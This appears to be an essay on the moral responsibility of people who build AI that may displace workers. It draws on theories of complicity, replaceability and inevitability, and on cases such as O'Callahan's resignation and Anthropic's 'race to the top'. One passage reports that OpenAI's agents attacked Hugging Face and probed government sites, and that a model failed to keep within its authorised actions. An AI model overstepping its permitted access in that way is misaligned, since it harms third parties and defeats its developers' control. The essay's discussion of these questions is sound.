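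Catholic moral theologians classify helpers mainly by what they intend. Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad intention, is never permissible. Helping without sharing that intention is called material cooperation, and it may be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself and the helper has a sufficient reason. The more closely the help is connected to the wrong, the weightier that reason must be.

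The user who wants help with her letters cooperates materially and remotely, so an ordinary reason such as convenience may justify her cooperation. The chief executive is much closer to the wrong, and profit would not justify his help. If he sold the system because he wanted the government to escape its citizens' control, his cooperation would be formal and no benefit could excuse it. Theologians also generally forbid helpers to take part in the wrongful act itself, whatever their motives. Technicians who set up the system to pick out the government's critics might be taking part in this way. *Digital complicity* similarly calls consultants co-principals if they customise and install a tracking database for an oppressive regime.

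The shared purpose factor has a similar role to formal cooperation, but Lepora and Goodin treat it as a matter of degree. The theologians' rule is stricter with someone who wants the wrong to happen. It is also easier for everyone else to apply because it does not require numbers.

### When nobody else does wrong

The government example depends on an obvious wrongdoer, but people could become obsolete without one, through sensible decisions like those of the hospital managers. If none of the managers' decisions was wrong, BF is zero and anyone who merely helped them bears no blame. This is the most serious problem for a charge of complicity, because gradual disempowerment may consist largely of such decisions.

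*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes a similar case on the Washington Beltway, where everybody drives too fast and at least one person dies each day. An average driver does not make the road more dangerous by being on it, and if he alone slowed down, he would make it slightly more dangerous. People die because of how everyone drives, but the drivers are not carrying out a plan together.

Kutz's principle covers harms as well as wrongs, so it can apply even if no member of a group did anything wrong individually. But it requires a group whose members intend to do their part in a common project, and hospitals, ministries and employers in different countries have none. Under his account, a researcher can be accountable for what her laboratory does, but it is harder to hold her accountable for what a whole economy does.

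A critic using Lepora and Goodin's account could look for narrower wrongs within the larger process, such as a company hiding unfavourable test results or a regulator neglecting her duties. Some people would then be complicit in the hiding or the neglect, but not automatically in everything that followed.

In *Complicity*, a chapter in a philosophy handbook, Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that much of what people call complicity is ordinary responsibility for what one causes. He compares two ways a man might try to kill an enemy. In one, the man asks a friend to do it and reckons there is a 60% chance that the friend will. In the other, he builds a machine that works 60% of the time. The enemy dies in both cases, and Bazargan-Forward argues that the man is liable in both because he culpably caused the death. On his view, it makes no difference that in the first case the friend chose to do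 the killing.

If he is right, a builder who recklessly risks making people powerless can be directly to blame, even if every hospital and ministry that adopts her product acts reasonably.

Direct blame fits a laboratory or its chief executive better than it fits a junior engineer, whose own contribution to the risk may be tiny. But if the laboratory acts recklessly, she can be complicit in that wrong. She meets Kutz's condition by taking part in it. Because she also contributes to it, she meets Lepora and Goodin's condition if she knows, or should know, that the laboratory is acting recklessly. This is the most promising way to extend the charge to employees, but it works only if the laboratory is first shown to have done wrong.

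### Intention without effect

A different objection to Kutz's account is that an intention with no effect seems too weak to make someone liable for a harm. Suppose a researcher joins a reckless laboratory, every experiment she runs fails, and nobody there ever uses her work. She meant to do her part, so on Kutz's view she is accountable for what the laboratory does. She should plausibly feel uneasy and ask herself why she joined, but it is much less plausible that she owes compensation to people her work never affected. Her intention may reflect badly on her character, but it does not explain how they were harmed.

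Lepora and Goodin handle this case better because they require at least a potential contribution, judged by what someone could have expected at the time. When the researcher began her experiments, they might well have succeeded, so she had a small case to answer. If her employer had secretly given her tasks that could never matter, she would not have been complicit.

Potential contributions raise a separate problem. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin and receives far more than he needs, so one woman's donation is never used. She may have made the murder slightly more likely, but Bazargan-Forward doubts that this explains why she is liable for it, since her money made no difference in the end. He argues instead that she is liable because she authorised the villain to act on her behalf. Someone who sets a goal that others agree to pursue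 can be liable for what they foreseeably do in pursuit of it, whether or not she caused them to do it.

Authorisation would make some of the people who fund AI complicit. Investors who pay a company to automate all work have asked it to do so on their behalf, and they are not excused even if other investors had already given enough money. A user who buys a subscription has asked the company only to provide the service.

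### How far complicity spreads

If a small, knowing contribution is enough for complicity, very many people are complicit. Customers pay for AI, universities train the engineers, and local councils approve data centres. Lepora and Goodin accept the low threshold because they want people to recognise the problem early. Their reviewer in Ethics & International Affairs says they hope people will examine their choices before committing to a damaging course. He finds the framework "a bit clunky" but expects it to help people think through their options.

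The drawback of this account is that the public learns very little from an accusation of complicity. A headline calling both the chief executive and the user complicit would be accurate, although his blame in the table is about 5,000 times hers. Lepora and Goodin can account for that difference only if people ask how complicit someone is, and public accusations often leave that question out.

Kutz draws a narrower boundary that excludes most users, because they are not trying to do their part in a laboratory's project. But it includes some people who seem innocent. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* says that a person who chooses to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people has a moral problem, even if she had no reason to know about the negligence. A laboratory's cleaner might also count as a participant, since she means to do her part in keeping the place running. Lepora and Goodin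 would be more lenient with the shareholder and the cleaner if neither could have known about any wrong.

In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan separate the scope of a person's blame (which contributions she answers for) from its degree. The scope widens as members of a group share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. A pretraining team that plans its work together might therefore answer for one another's contributions, while users who have never met would answer only for their own. Someone who cleans the team's offices shares few of its plans and has little influence over them, so she would answer for much less than the researchers.

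## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

People can admit to contributing to a harm and still say that their contribution makes no difference, because the harm would have happened anyway. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, heard colleagues reason this way about their own work. In *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025), he describes a three-week tour of the company's offices, during which he asked people about mass unemployment, human irrelevance and extinction. Most believed they were moving quickly towards AGI. They expected it to devastate paid employment and generally doubted that it would do more good than harm, but they thought it was inevitable and argued that "if we don't do it, someone else will, and we'll probably do it better".

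These are one critic's impressions of conversations he started himself, so they don't establish how common the view is. The reply also mixes several defences:

- Each person's share of the work is too small to matter.
- A replacement would do the same job. This is the replaceability argument.
- The technology is inevitable, so it would arrive even if the whole company closed.

The colleagues' last remark, that they would "do it better", is a separate claim about whether careful developers should lead.

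The defences apply to different people. A chief executive cannot say that his share is small, but he can say that the board could replace him. An engineer with a rare skill may be hard to replace, but she can say that a rival company might finish the same work a few months later. If the technology was inevitable, everyone in the industry would have a defence for its arrival, but not for how they built it.

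### A share too small to matter

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each villager has a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits then come to have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit takes enough from anyone for the victim to notice, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

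Derek Parfit develops the point in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considers it a mistake to ignore an effect because it is tiny or imperceptible when it falls on very many people. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but together the torturers cause agony. AI can likewise spread the effects of one engineer's work over billions of people, although she may expect them to benefit.

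A model's release cannot be divided up the way beans can, and most single improvements do not change its date. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers a way to deal with such cases. If a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time, only one purchase in every 25 triggers a new order. A shopper who cannot tell which purchase that will be should treat hers as having a 1-in-25 chance of adding 25 birds, which is one bird on average.

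Kagan's calculation can go wrong if a buffer absorbs small changes. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Budolfson. A producer makes 20,000 shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would increase production if sales reached 18,000, but they never have, so the chance that one extra sale affects production is far below 1 in 18,000. An AI company that has fixed a launch date has similar slack, because an engineer who finishes two days early waits for everyone else.

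Julia Nefsky, replying to Kagan in the same year, argued that some collective harms may have no trigger. Gradual disempowerment may be one of them, since there might be no single product whose launch makes people lose their influence. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome does not depend on it. The act helps if, at the time, the outcome might still not occur because too few people act that way. If she is right, engineers can help disempower people as long as it is uncertain whether enough others will do the same.

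Katz goes further and argues that people contribute even to a harm that is already certain. He imagines 10,000 strangers throwing rocks that all hit a man at the same moment, when ten would have been enough to kill him. Katz counts each thrower as a cause, as Thompson does with the two managers who approve a faulty product, because each rock belongs to groups of ten that would not have been enough without it. He claims only that this theory of causation fits most people's judgements about such cases, not that it is the correct one.

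Being a cause does not settle how much someone is to blame. Katz's main example is Carla, who knowingly buys a dress made by slaves from a retailer with a million other customers for such dresses. He thinks she is complicit, but so slightly that the needs of a family on a tight budget might outweigh it. If she could easily afford a dress from a better supplier, he thinks the purchase may be wrong, though he is not sure. He also notes that if every tiny contribution to a grave harm were very wrong, it might be wrong to turn on a gas oven, which creates a very small risk of killing someone.

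An engineer contributes much more to a laboratory than Carla does to a shop, since the engineer gives it most of her working week and was hard to recruit. She would need at least a rough idea of how much she contributes to weigh it against her reasons for contributing.

### What one engineer adds

Suppose 5,000 staff bring an AI system into use a year earlier than it would otherwise have arrived, and one of them is 5% better at her job than the person who would replace her. An equal share of a year is about 105 minutes. Her replacement would have contributed nearly all of that, so she personally brings the system forward by about five minutes. Across 8 billion people, her effect is

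8,000,000,000 × 1/5,000 × 0.05 = 80,000 person-years

of earlier exposure to the system.

Whether that is good or bad depends on what the system does. About 60 million people die each year. If the system prevented a tenth of these deaths, having it a year earlier would save 6 million lives, and her five minutes would save 60. But suppose arriving a year earlier raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, because researchers had less time to make the system safe. Her five minutes would then add a one in ten million chance of extinction, or 800 deaths on average in a population of 8 billion. The inputs are invented, but they show that a seemingly negligible share can still matter a great deal.

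The result changes sharply with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Her effect on the arrival date | Person-years of earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes earlier | 80,000 |
| Nobody replaces her | 105 minutes earlier | 1.6 million |
| A rival would have released the same system a month later | 26 seconds earlier | About 6,700 |
| Her replacement is exactly as good | No effect | 0 |
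| Her replacement is 5% better | 5 minutes later | −80,000 |

If her replacement leaves another AI company to take her job, that company then has a vacancy, and the industry has still lost one person's work unless somebody new joins the industry. If skilled people are scarce, her effect on AI as a whole may therefore be closer to 105 minutes than to five.

The sum also assumes that everyone's work contributes equally. One person might have an idea that saves the company three months, while another spends a year on a feature that is never released. If launches move only by whole days, five minutes earlier on average could mean a 1-in-274 chance of moving the launch by a day, or a much smaller chance if the schedule has slack. And the sum covers only timing, though a safety researcher might make the system much less dangerous without affecting the launch date.

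### What a replacement does and does not excuse

Parfit accepts one part of the replaceability argument, that people should subtract what would have happened without them when they judge the difference they make. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water, whom four people can save by standing on a platform. A woman could be one of the four, or she could save ten other people elsewhere while a fifth person takes her place. If she credited herself with a quarter of the hundred lives, she would stay, and the ten would die even though the hundred would have been saved without her. An engineer may likewise subtract what her replacement would have done when she works out what difference her job makes, whether that difference is good or bad.

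But Parfit also describes two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit thinks neither is innocent, since an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. Two laboratories that each say the other would build the same dangerous system are in a similar position. Neither can prevent the harm by withdrawing alone, but they are causing it together and could prevent it if both withdrew.

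Unlike the other gunman, an engineer's replacement has not yet done anything. This weakens the engineer's excuse in one respect, because if she does the work, she is the one who wrote the code, even if he was willing to write it. Kutz would hold her accountable simply for taking part. Someone who thinks people are responsible only for the difference they make would reply that she has made none if her replacement is equally good.

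If that reply were a complete excuse, people could do almost any terrible job that someone else was willing to do. A hired killer, for example, would be blameless whenever the gang had another one available. Most people would reject that conclusion, which suggests that they care about what a person does as well as what changes because of it.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gives the best-known example of such a refusal in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children. His wife has to work to support them, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without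 scruples who will probably pursue it more enthusiastically.

If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thinks this overlooks that George himself would be doing the research. Utilitarianism holds George as responsible for what the keener man would do as for his own actions, whereas Williams holds that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the convictions on which he has built his life. Williams thinks that requiring him to set it aside whenever doing so would produce better results is an attack on his integrity.

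A critic could call George self-indulgent. If the keener man finishes a weapon two years sooner than George would have, George's clear conscience does not help its victims. This objection is serious when the difference in results is large, and Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs results. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but offers to release nineteen if a visiting traveller shoots one. Williams thought the traveller should probably do it, although not as easily as a utilitarian would suppose. George has much less reason to take the job, because nobody has told him that particular people will die if he refuses, and the older chemist is only guessing how the other man would work.

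Katz gives further reasons to avoid even a tiny contribution to a wrong. Someone who knowingly contributes may show disrespect for the victims and act against her own values. Following the philosopher Julia Driver, he adds that a habit of small contributions could make a person indifferent to wrongdoing, so that she makes large ones too. This seems a real danger in a company, where an engineer who joins to do minor work may be promoted to direct a large project ten years later.

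But integrity only gives people a reason to refuse work they object to. An engineer who believes that AI will make people's lives better does not betray her convictions by building it. If she is wrong, the case against her has to rest on what she should have known and on the risk she imposed on others.

### O'Callahan's resignation

O'Callahan was in a position like George's, because he believed AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity and worked for a company that was building it. In November 2025 he considered resigning almost every day. He stayed because his work was far removed from improving AI's abilities and would probably increase the capacity to run AI only over a fairly long period. But he thought he and his colleagues should weigh the good they were doing against their personal culpability for speeding AI up. Because he believed God would also weigh that culpability, he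 found the argument that "someone else will" much less persuasive.

He resigned in late September 2026. Financial Express reports that he had worked on tools for designing chips, and that his team aimed to make AI much cheaper and quicker to respond. He had found it "practically impossible" to move to a project at Google that would not speed up AI. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) quotes his answer to the claim that his contribution was too small to matter. Millions of people are helping to speed up AI, he wrote, so his slowing down would have a minimal but nonzero effect, and some of his skills were uncommon. In the example of the 5,000 staff, uncommon skills would mean a larger gap between him and his replacement.

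His resignation letter also gives a reason for leaving that does not depend on how much effect he had. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), he wrote that, as a follower of Jesus, he could not ignore the effects of his work. He thought there was a real risk, but not a certainty, that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and that pursuing it in the near future was very probably irresponsible.

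For O'Callahan, results and integrity both favoured leaving. They would have conflicted if he had expected someone to take over his job and do it faster. He had considered trying to influence events from inside the company, but concluded that the effect did not seem significant and that he could also influence them from outside.

During his tour in 2025, O'Callahan also asked colleagues whether Google would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat. Some said they would quit if it did. Their resignations would have done little to reduce the supply if OpenAI was going to offer it anyway, so they apparently felt they should not help make some things, whoever else made them. O'Callahan was struck that erotic chat was a firmer limit for them than the threat to humanity's existence. Anyone who would resign over a chatbot on those grounds cannot consistently treat "someone else will" as a complete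 justification for building AGI.

### Whether the technology is inevitable

In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argue that technology inevitably follows a path set by physical limits and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, whereas most people imagine it as a ship with a captain. As evidence, they note that inventors have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact with one another developed similar technologies. They expect full automation to come because it will be so valuable, and think people can choose only whether to hasten it or to leave that to others.

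Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. On 14 February 1876, both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. But nobody was trying to stop either of them, so the coincidence is weak evidence about whether a society can refuse a technology it has decided against.

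Sparrow has criticised "naive inevitabilism", and it is certainly naive to infer from "this will happen eventually" that it does not matter when it happens or who does it. A murderer is not excused because the victim would have died eventually anyway. If full automation arrived in 2085 rather than 2035, people would have fifty more years to secure their incomes and their influence. Mechanize's founders accept that people can hasten automation, and they are trying to do so, which by their own account makes them answerable for its coming sooner. They also have a commercial interest in the forecast, like the company heads whom Griffin suspects of talking up AGI.

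Governments and scientists have held back some technologies. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of people, and three decades later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has a much more mixed record. Most countries appear to have kept to it, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

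These cases show that societies sometimes refuse a technology, but AI would be harder to refuse than most of the technologies involved. There is little money or military power to gain from cloning a person, and a great deal to gain from AI that can do most work. The Soviet programme shows that a government may break an agreement when it expects an advantage and thinks it won't be caught. Large data centres are easier to find than a laboratory that grows bacteria, which might help governments check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI, at least while the most capable models need so much computing power.

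O'Callahan described the problem as one of prisoners' dilemmas. Two laboratories may both want to slow down, yet each presses ahead because it would lose by slowing alone, much as each hospital would leave the training of doctors to the others. This may feel inevitable from inside either company, but a rule that bound both could change it, so he called for strong national and international regulation. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also signed. He writes in *Eyes Above The Waves* that he signed it for the "very simple reason" that he agreed with it.

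### What the 2026 pauses show

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused more training after further incidents and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*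 (2026).

OpenAI's pauses, including its cancellation of a release a few weeks before the date, are good evidence that executives at a leading laboratory can delay valuable work, even while rivals are close behind. They are weaker evidence that a laboratory would make a lasting sacrifice for the public's benefit, because the first pause was short and OpenAI had selfish reasons for all of them. A model that breaks into other organisations' computers could bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

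None of the pauses was meant to stop people becoming obsolete, either. Employers would rather replace staff with an AI that follows instructions than with one that doesn't, so fixing the fault would probably make OpenAI's model better at taking over people's jobs. A company holding back to protect workers would have to delay even a model that worked perfectly.

OpenAI's competitors did not stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Customers waiting for OpenAI's model could therefore buy a rival's, which supports the replaceability argument for companies. But both companies must have been preparing these models for months, so the launches do not show that anyone sped up because OpenAI had slowed down. Finding out would require comparing the rivals' plans before and after the pauses. If they did not speed up, OpenAI's restraint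 gave the world some time, even though other models came out.

It is also not certain that competitors would always carry on. Infobae reports that Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and that Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, replied that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentives to set its own pace. Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax, said that a slowdown would help competitors such as China, and promised that the United States would not allow one. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump. A builder can reasonably cite these statements as evidence that someone else would carry on. But they reflect decisions by particular people, and a builder whose company lobbied for the policy of not allowing a slowdown can hardly use that policy as an excuse.

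## Staying, leaving and making amends

O'Callahan's colleagues said that someone else would build AGI if they stopped, and that they themselves would probably do it better. The second claim is a stronger defence than replaceability, because people who offer it claim that their involvement makes the outcome better. They reason that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful people should help to build it, since otherwise careless people will build it without them.

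Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021, is the company most closely associated with this defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's middle way as a "race to the top", in which a careful company's commercial success gives its rivals a reason to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, for example, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes Anthropic can in this way make AI less risky than it would be without the company.

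### How small the margin may be

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without a careful company. The company's safer practices, including those that rivals copy, cut the risk by 4 percentage points. But it is also a strong competitor, so its rivals hurry, and this raises the risk by 3 points. The risk with the company is then 20 − 4 + 3 = 19%, so the world is slightly safer because the company exists.

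| Case | Cut from safer practice | Rise from competition | Risk with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own estimates | 4 points | 3 points | 19% |
| Rivals copy less than it hoped | 2 points | 3 points | 21% |
| Rivals hurry more than it feared | 4 points | 5 points | 21% |
| Both estimates are one point too rosy | 3 points | 4 points | 21% |
| Both are one point too gloomy | 5 points | 2 points | 17% |

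These numbers are invented, but nobody could estimate the real ones to within a point or two. If each of the company's two estimates were equally likely to be right, two points too high, or two points too low, the company would make the world more dangerous in three of the nine possible combinations. It would still reduce the risk on average, as long as it was no more likely to err in its own favor than against it.

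Amodei writes that the race to the top works better if Anthropic leads, but he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

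There is some evidence that AI companies copy their rivals' safety policies. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) notes that Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, setting out what it would do as its models became more dangerous, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within a year. This is much stronger evidence of imitation than of how much the policies reduced the risk.

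### Advice to people who work there

In advice last substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours says "it's complicated" whether an engineer should take a job at a company building advanced AI. It thinks some jobs in safety research, governance and security are among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even at a company that makes things worse overall. But it says most jobs at these companies, including those in sales and design, mainly speed up AI, and it recommends avoiding them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would take the job, partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talented people.

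80,000 Hours' advice has since become more urgent. In an October 2026 post listed in its *Archive* (2026), the organisation tells laboratory staff to ask whether their project is their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI, or to stop it going badly wrong. If it isn't, they should "move immediately". In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, posted in November, Wiblin urges staff to object loudly when their employers behave badly, and sometimes to resign and speak out. A safety researcher whose work reduces the danger could follow the advice in both posts without resigning.

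### Cures that would come later

Amodei's other defence is that more people will die if AI is delayed. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This defence would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals. It would also hold for a careless company, so it supports building AI without giving a reason to prefer Anthropic.

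If AI prevented a tenth of all deaths, as in the example of the 5,000 staff, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save the same number on average. A year's delay that lowered it by more than that would therefore save more people than it let die, even without counting anyone not yet born. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By his own estimate, then, the cures lost to a delay do not justify going at full speed, and he now argues for slowing down.

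The defence is more persuasive from someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that delay would not reduce it. Even then, it supports building AI that finds cures, which might not be the kind that replaces clerks. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models alone could transform medicine if people used them better. More powerful models might find the cures sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner.

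### Who decides which builder is careful

Most people think they are more careful than their competitors. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes the AI industry as a chain of companies whose founders each wanted to stop an earlier company from winning.

Money makes this kind of mistake more likely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Employees who own shares have a strong financial motive to believe that the company's safer practice is worth 4 points and its effect on competition only 3. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay makes it hard to leave, and that colleagues can gradually persuade a newcomer to take the risks less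 seriously. It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, to do what it thought was right. Sacrifices like these are better evidence than statements of good intentions, but outsiders need to be able to check them. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This access would help outsiders judge whether the company is as careful as it claims. It would not show them how much the company speeds up its rivals, so they could check the 4 in the example but not the 3.

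Some critics also doubt that Anthropic is careful about the right things. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the company has concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already do, including through ordinary errors.

### What the public has agreed to

A company could have all its numbers correct and still have no right to take the risk on everyone's behalf. *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that entering the final stage of the race is a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from "a private company's Slack", its internal chat. Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus that it would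 be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

If AI companies are accused of defying democracy at home, a builder can fairly reply that Americans elected a president who refuses to slow AI down, so the companies have their government's permission. That reply doesn't apply to a call-centre worker in Manila, who can't vote in American elections but might lose her job, or her life, because of what American companies build.

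Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and thinks slower progress would allow more time for public debate. Wiblin finds this hard to reconcile with a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in autumn 2026. The bill would have let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court that the danger was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin also thinks its drafters meant to stop individual states from halting a model. He accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving wide powers to an administration that has been hostile to it. But he says the bill would leave Anthropic largely free to decide for itself when the risk had become too high. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft, though Wiblin thinks the changes are too small.

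### Promises that weaken under competition

The safer-builder defence depends on the careful company staying careful when caution puts it at a competitive disadvantage. In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model if it reached a certain level of capability and the company could not be confident that it would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". CP24 (2026) describes the new framework as nonbinding and says Anthropic expects to change it. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

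That argument may be correct, but it is also the argument for founding the company. If "others would do it worse" justifies both entering the race and dropping a safeguard to stay in it, it could justify dropping the next safeguard too. In the example, each safeguard the company dropped would reduce the 4 points and leave the 3 unchanged. Eventually the company would be one more competitor, no safer than the rest, even though each decision had seemed reasonable.

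Like Anthropic, OpenAI has given itself this option. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 it allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If the companies watch each other, each may take the other's lower standard as a reason to lower its own.

A company can still pause without having promised to. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training after the summer's hacking incidents, months after Anthropic had dropped its pledge. But the companies could have decided otherwise. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment would be much more useful if he also said what evidence would convince him and let someone without shares in the company judge whether it had appeared.

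### A safe system still replaces workers

"Safe" in these arguments mostly means that an AI does what its developers intend and that criminals cannot misuse it. An accountant can still lose her job to a system that meets both conditions. 80,000 Hours notes that alignment research can even speed up the adoption of AI by making it more useful.

For economic obsolescence, then, the first number in the example may be close to zero or even on the wrong side of it, while the second is unchanged. A careful laboratory that brings automation forward by a year has the same effect on the accountant as a careless one. Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" as a risk separate from losing control of AI and from misuse. In the second essay he proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and the pace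 of progress at the frontier. None of them is about displaced workers, although a slower pace would give those workers more time to prepare.

A careful company could still treat workers better than a careless one, for example by supporting higher taxes on itself. But that is a different kind of care from testing a model for dangerous behaviour, and a company might be excellent at one and poor at the other.

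The defence covers lost influence somewhat better. If the alternative to an American company is a dictatorship that would use AI against its own citizens, people are more likely to keep their influence with the American company in the lead. But Drago and Laine expect governments to lose interest in citizens whose work they no longer need, and this could happen in a democracy even if its AI was completely obedient. Some critics also say Anthropic's plan would end with people handing power to AI, a charge that thezvi calls "Handoverism" in *AI #196*. He does not think Anthropic has a plan definite enough to deserve the name.

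### Wiener and Weizenbaum

In January 1947 The Atlantic published a letter by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. An engineer working on guided missiles had asked him for a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused. He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information was not necessarily an innocent act, and that he did not intend to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He told the engineer that he was free to ask the government for the paper, so Wiener did not expect his refusal to stop the missiles, and there is no sign that it did. He refused because he did not want to help build them himself.

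Two years later, he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, to warn that factories without workers were coming and could cause disastrous unemployment. A large industrial company had approached him about automatic machinery, and he said he did not want to contribute to "selling labor down the river". He offered to support Reuther whether the union wanted to suppress the ideas or to help produce the machines and secure the profits for workers. Reuther was interested, but the union never became an owner of automatic factories.

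Joseph Weizenbaum stayed in computing but argued that its practitioners should not do certain kinds of work. In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers tasks that call for respect, understanding and love between human beings, such as a judge's or a therapist's work, whether or not computers could do them. He also opposed any use of computers that would obviously have irreversible side effects nobody could fully foresee, unless it met a pressing human need that people could not meet in another way.

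Weizenbaum's first rule would protect therapists and judges but do little for bookkeepers, whose clients mostly want accurate accounts. The second is much broader. Automating most of an economy within a few decades might well have irreversible effects that nobody could foresee, so a builder would have to show that it met a pressing need. Curing diseases would qualify, but cheaper bookkeeping probably would not. Weizenbaum's book influenced the ethics of computing for decades, but companies still went on to sell chatbots that act as therapists.

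### Rotblat and the reason that ran out

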